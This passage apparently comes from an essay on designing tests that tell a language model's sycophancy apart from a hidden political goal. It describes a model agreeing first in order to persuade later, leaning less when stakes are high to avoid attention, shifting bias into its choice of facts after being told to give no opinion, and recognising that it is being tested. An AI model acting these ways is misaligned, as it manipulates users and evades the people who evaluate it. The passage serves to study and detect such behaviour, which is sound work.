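In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, the models' conclusions changed with the audience. A habit of agreeing with people explains this better than a fixed bias or an effort to win conservatives over to the left. The experiment doesn't entirely rule out a political goal, because it used questionnaires, and a model might agree with someone first in order to persuade them later.

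To vary the stakes, a tester could ask about the same ballot measure a week before the vote and a week after it, or describe the race as close in one prompt and hopeless in another. The results would need careful interpretation, because a developer may have instructed the model to be more cautious near an election, and a model with a goal might lean less when the stakes are high to avoid attention.

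To test whether blocking one outlet for a bias shifts it to another, the tester could instruct our fare assistant to give no opinion on fares, then ask it to choose facts about the railway for a school handout. Suppose 52 percent of the facts favored the fare increase before the instruction. The lean looks fixed if the figure stays at 52 percent, but a rise to 60 percent would suggest that the assistant may now be favoring the increase through its choice of facts instead. The tester should also see what happens after an instruction to give no opinion on football, since any new instruction might change the answers.

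All these tests are weaker if the model can detect that it is being tested. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the likely questioner, 94 percent of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. Prompts that resemble real users' conversations would reduce this problem.

Even if a model clearly adapted its behavior to reach a goal, that wouldn't show whose goal it was. Velez and colleagues' chatbot waited for a natural opening and argued for or against basic income depending on the person's view. An outsider who saw only its conversations might have concluded that the model had learned a goal of its own, when it was following the researchers' instructions. An investigator would therefore need to see the model's instructions and training data. If these didn't explain the behavior, a learned goal would become more plausible, but the investigator would still have to test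 that explanation by using it to predict what the model would do next.
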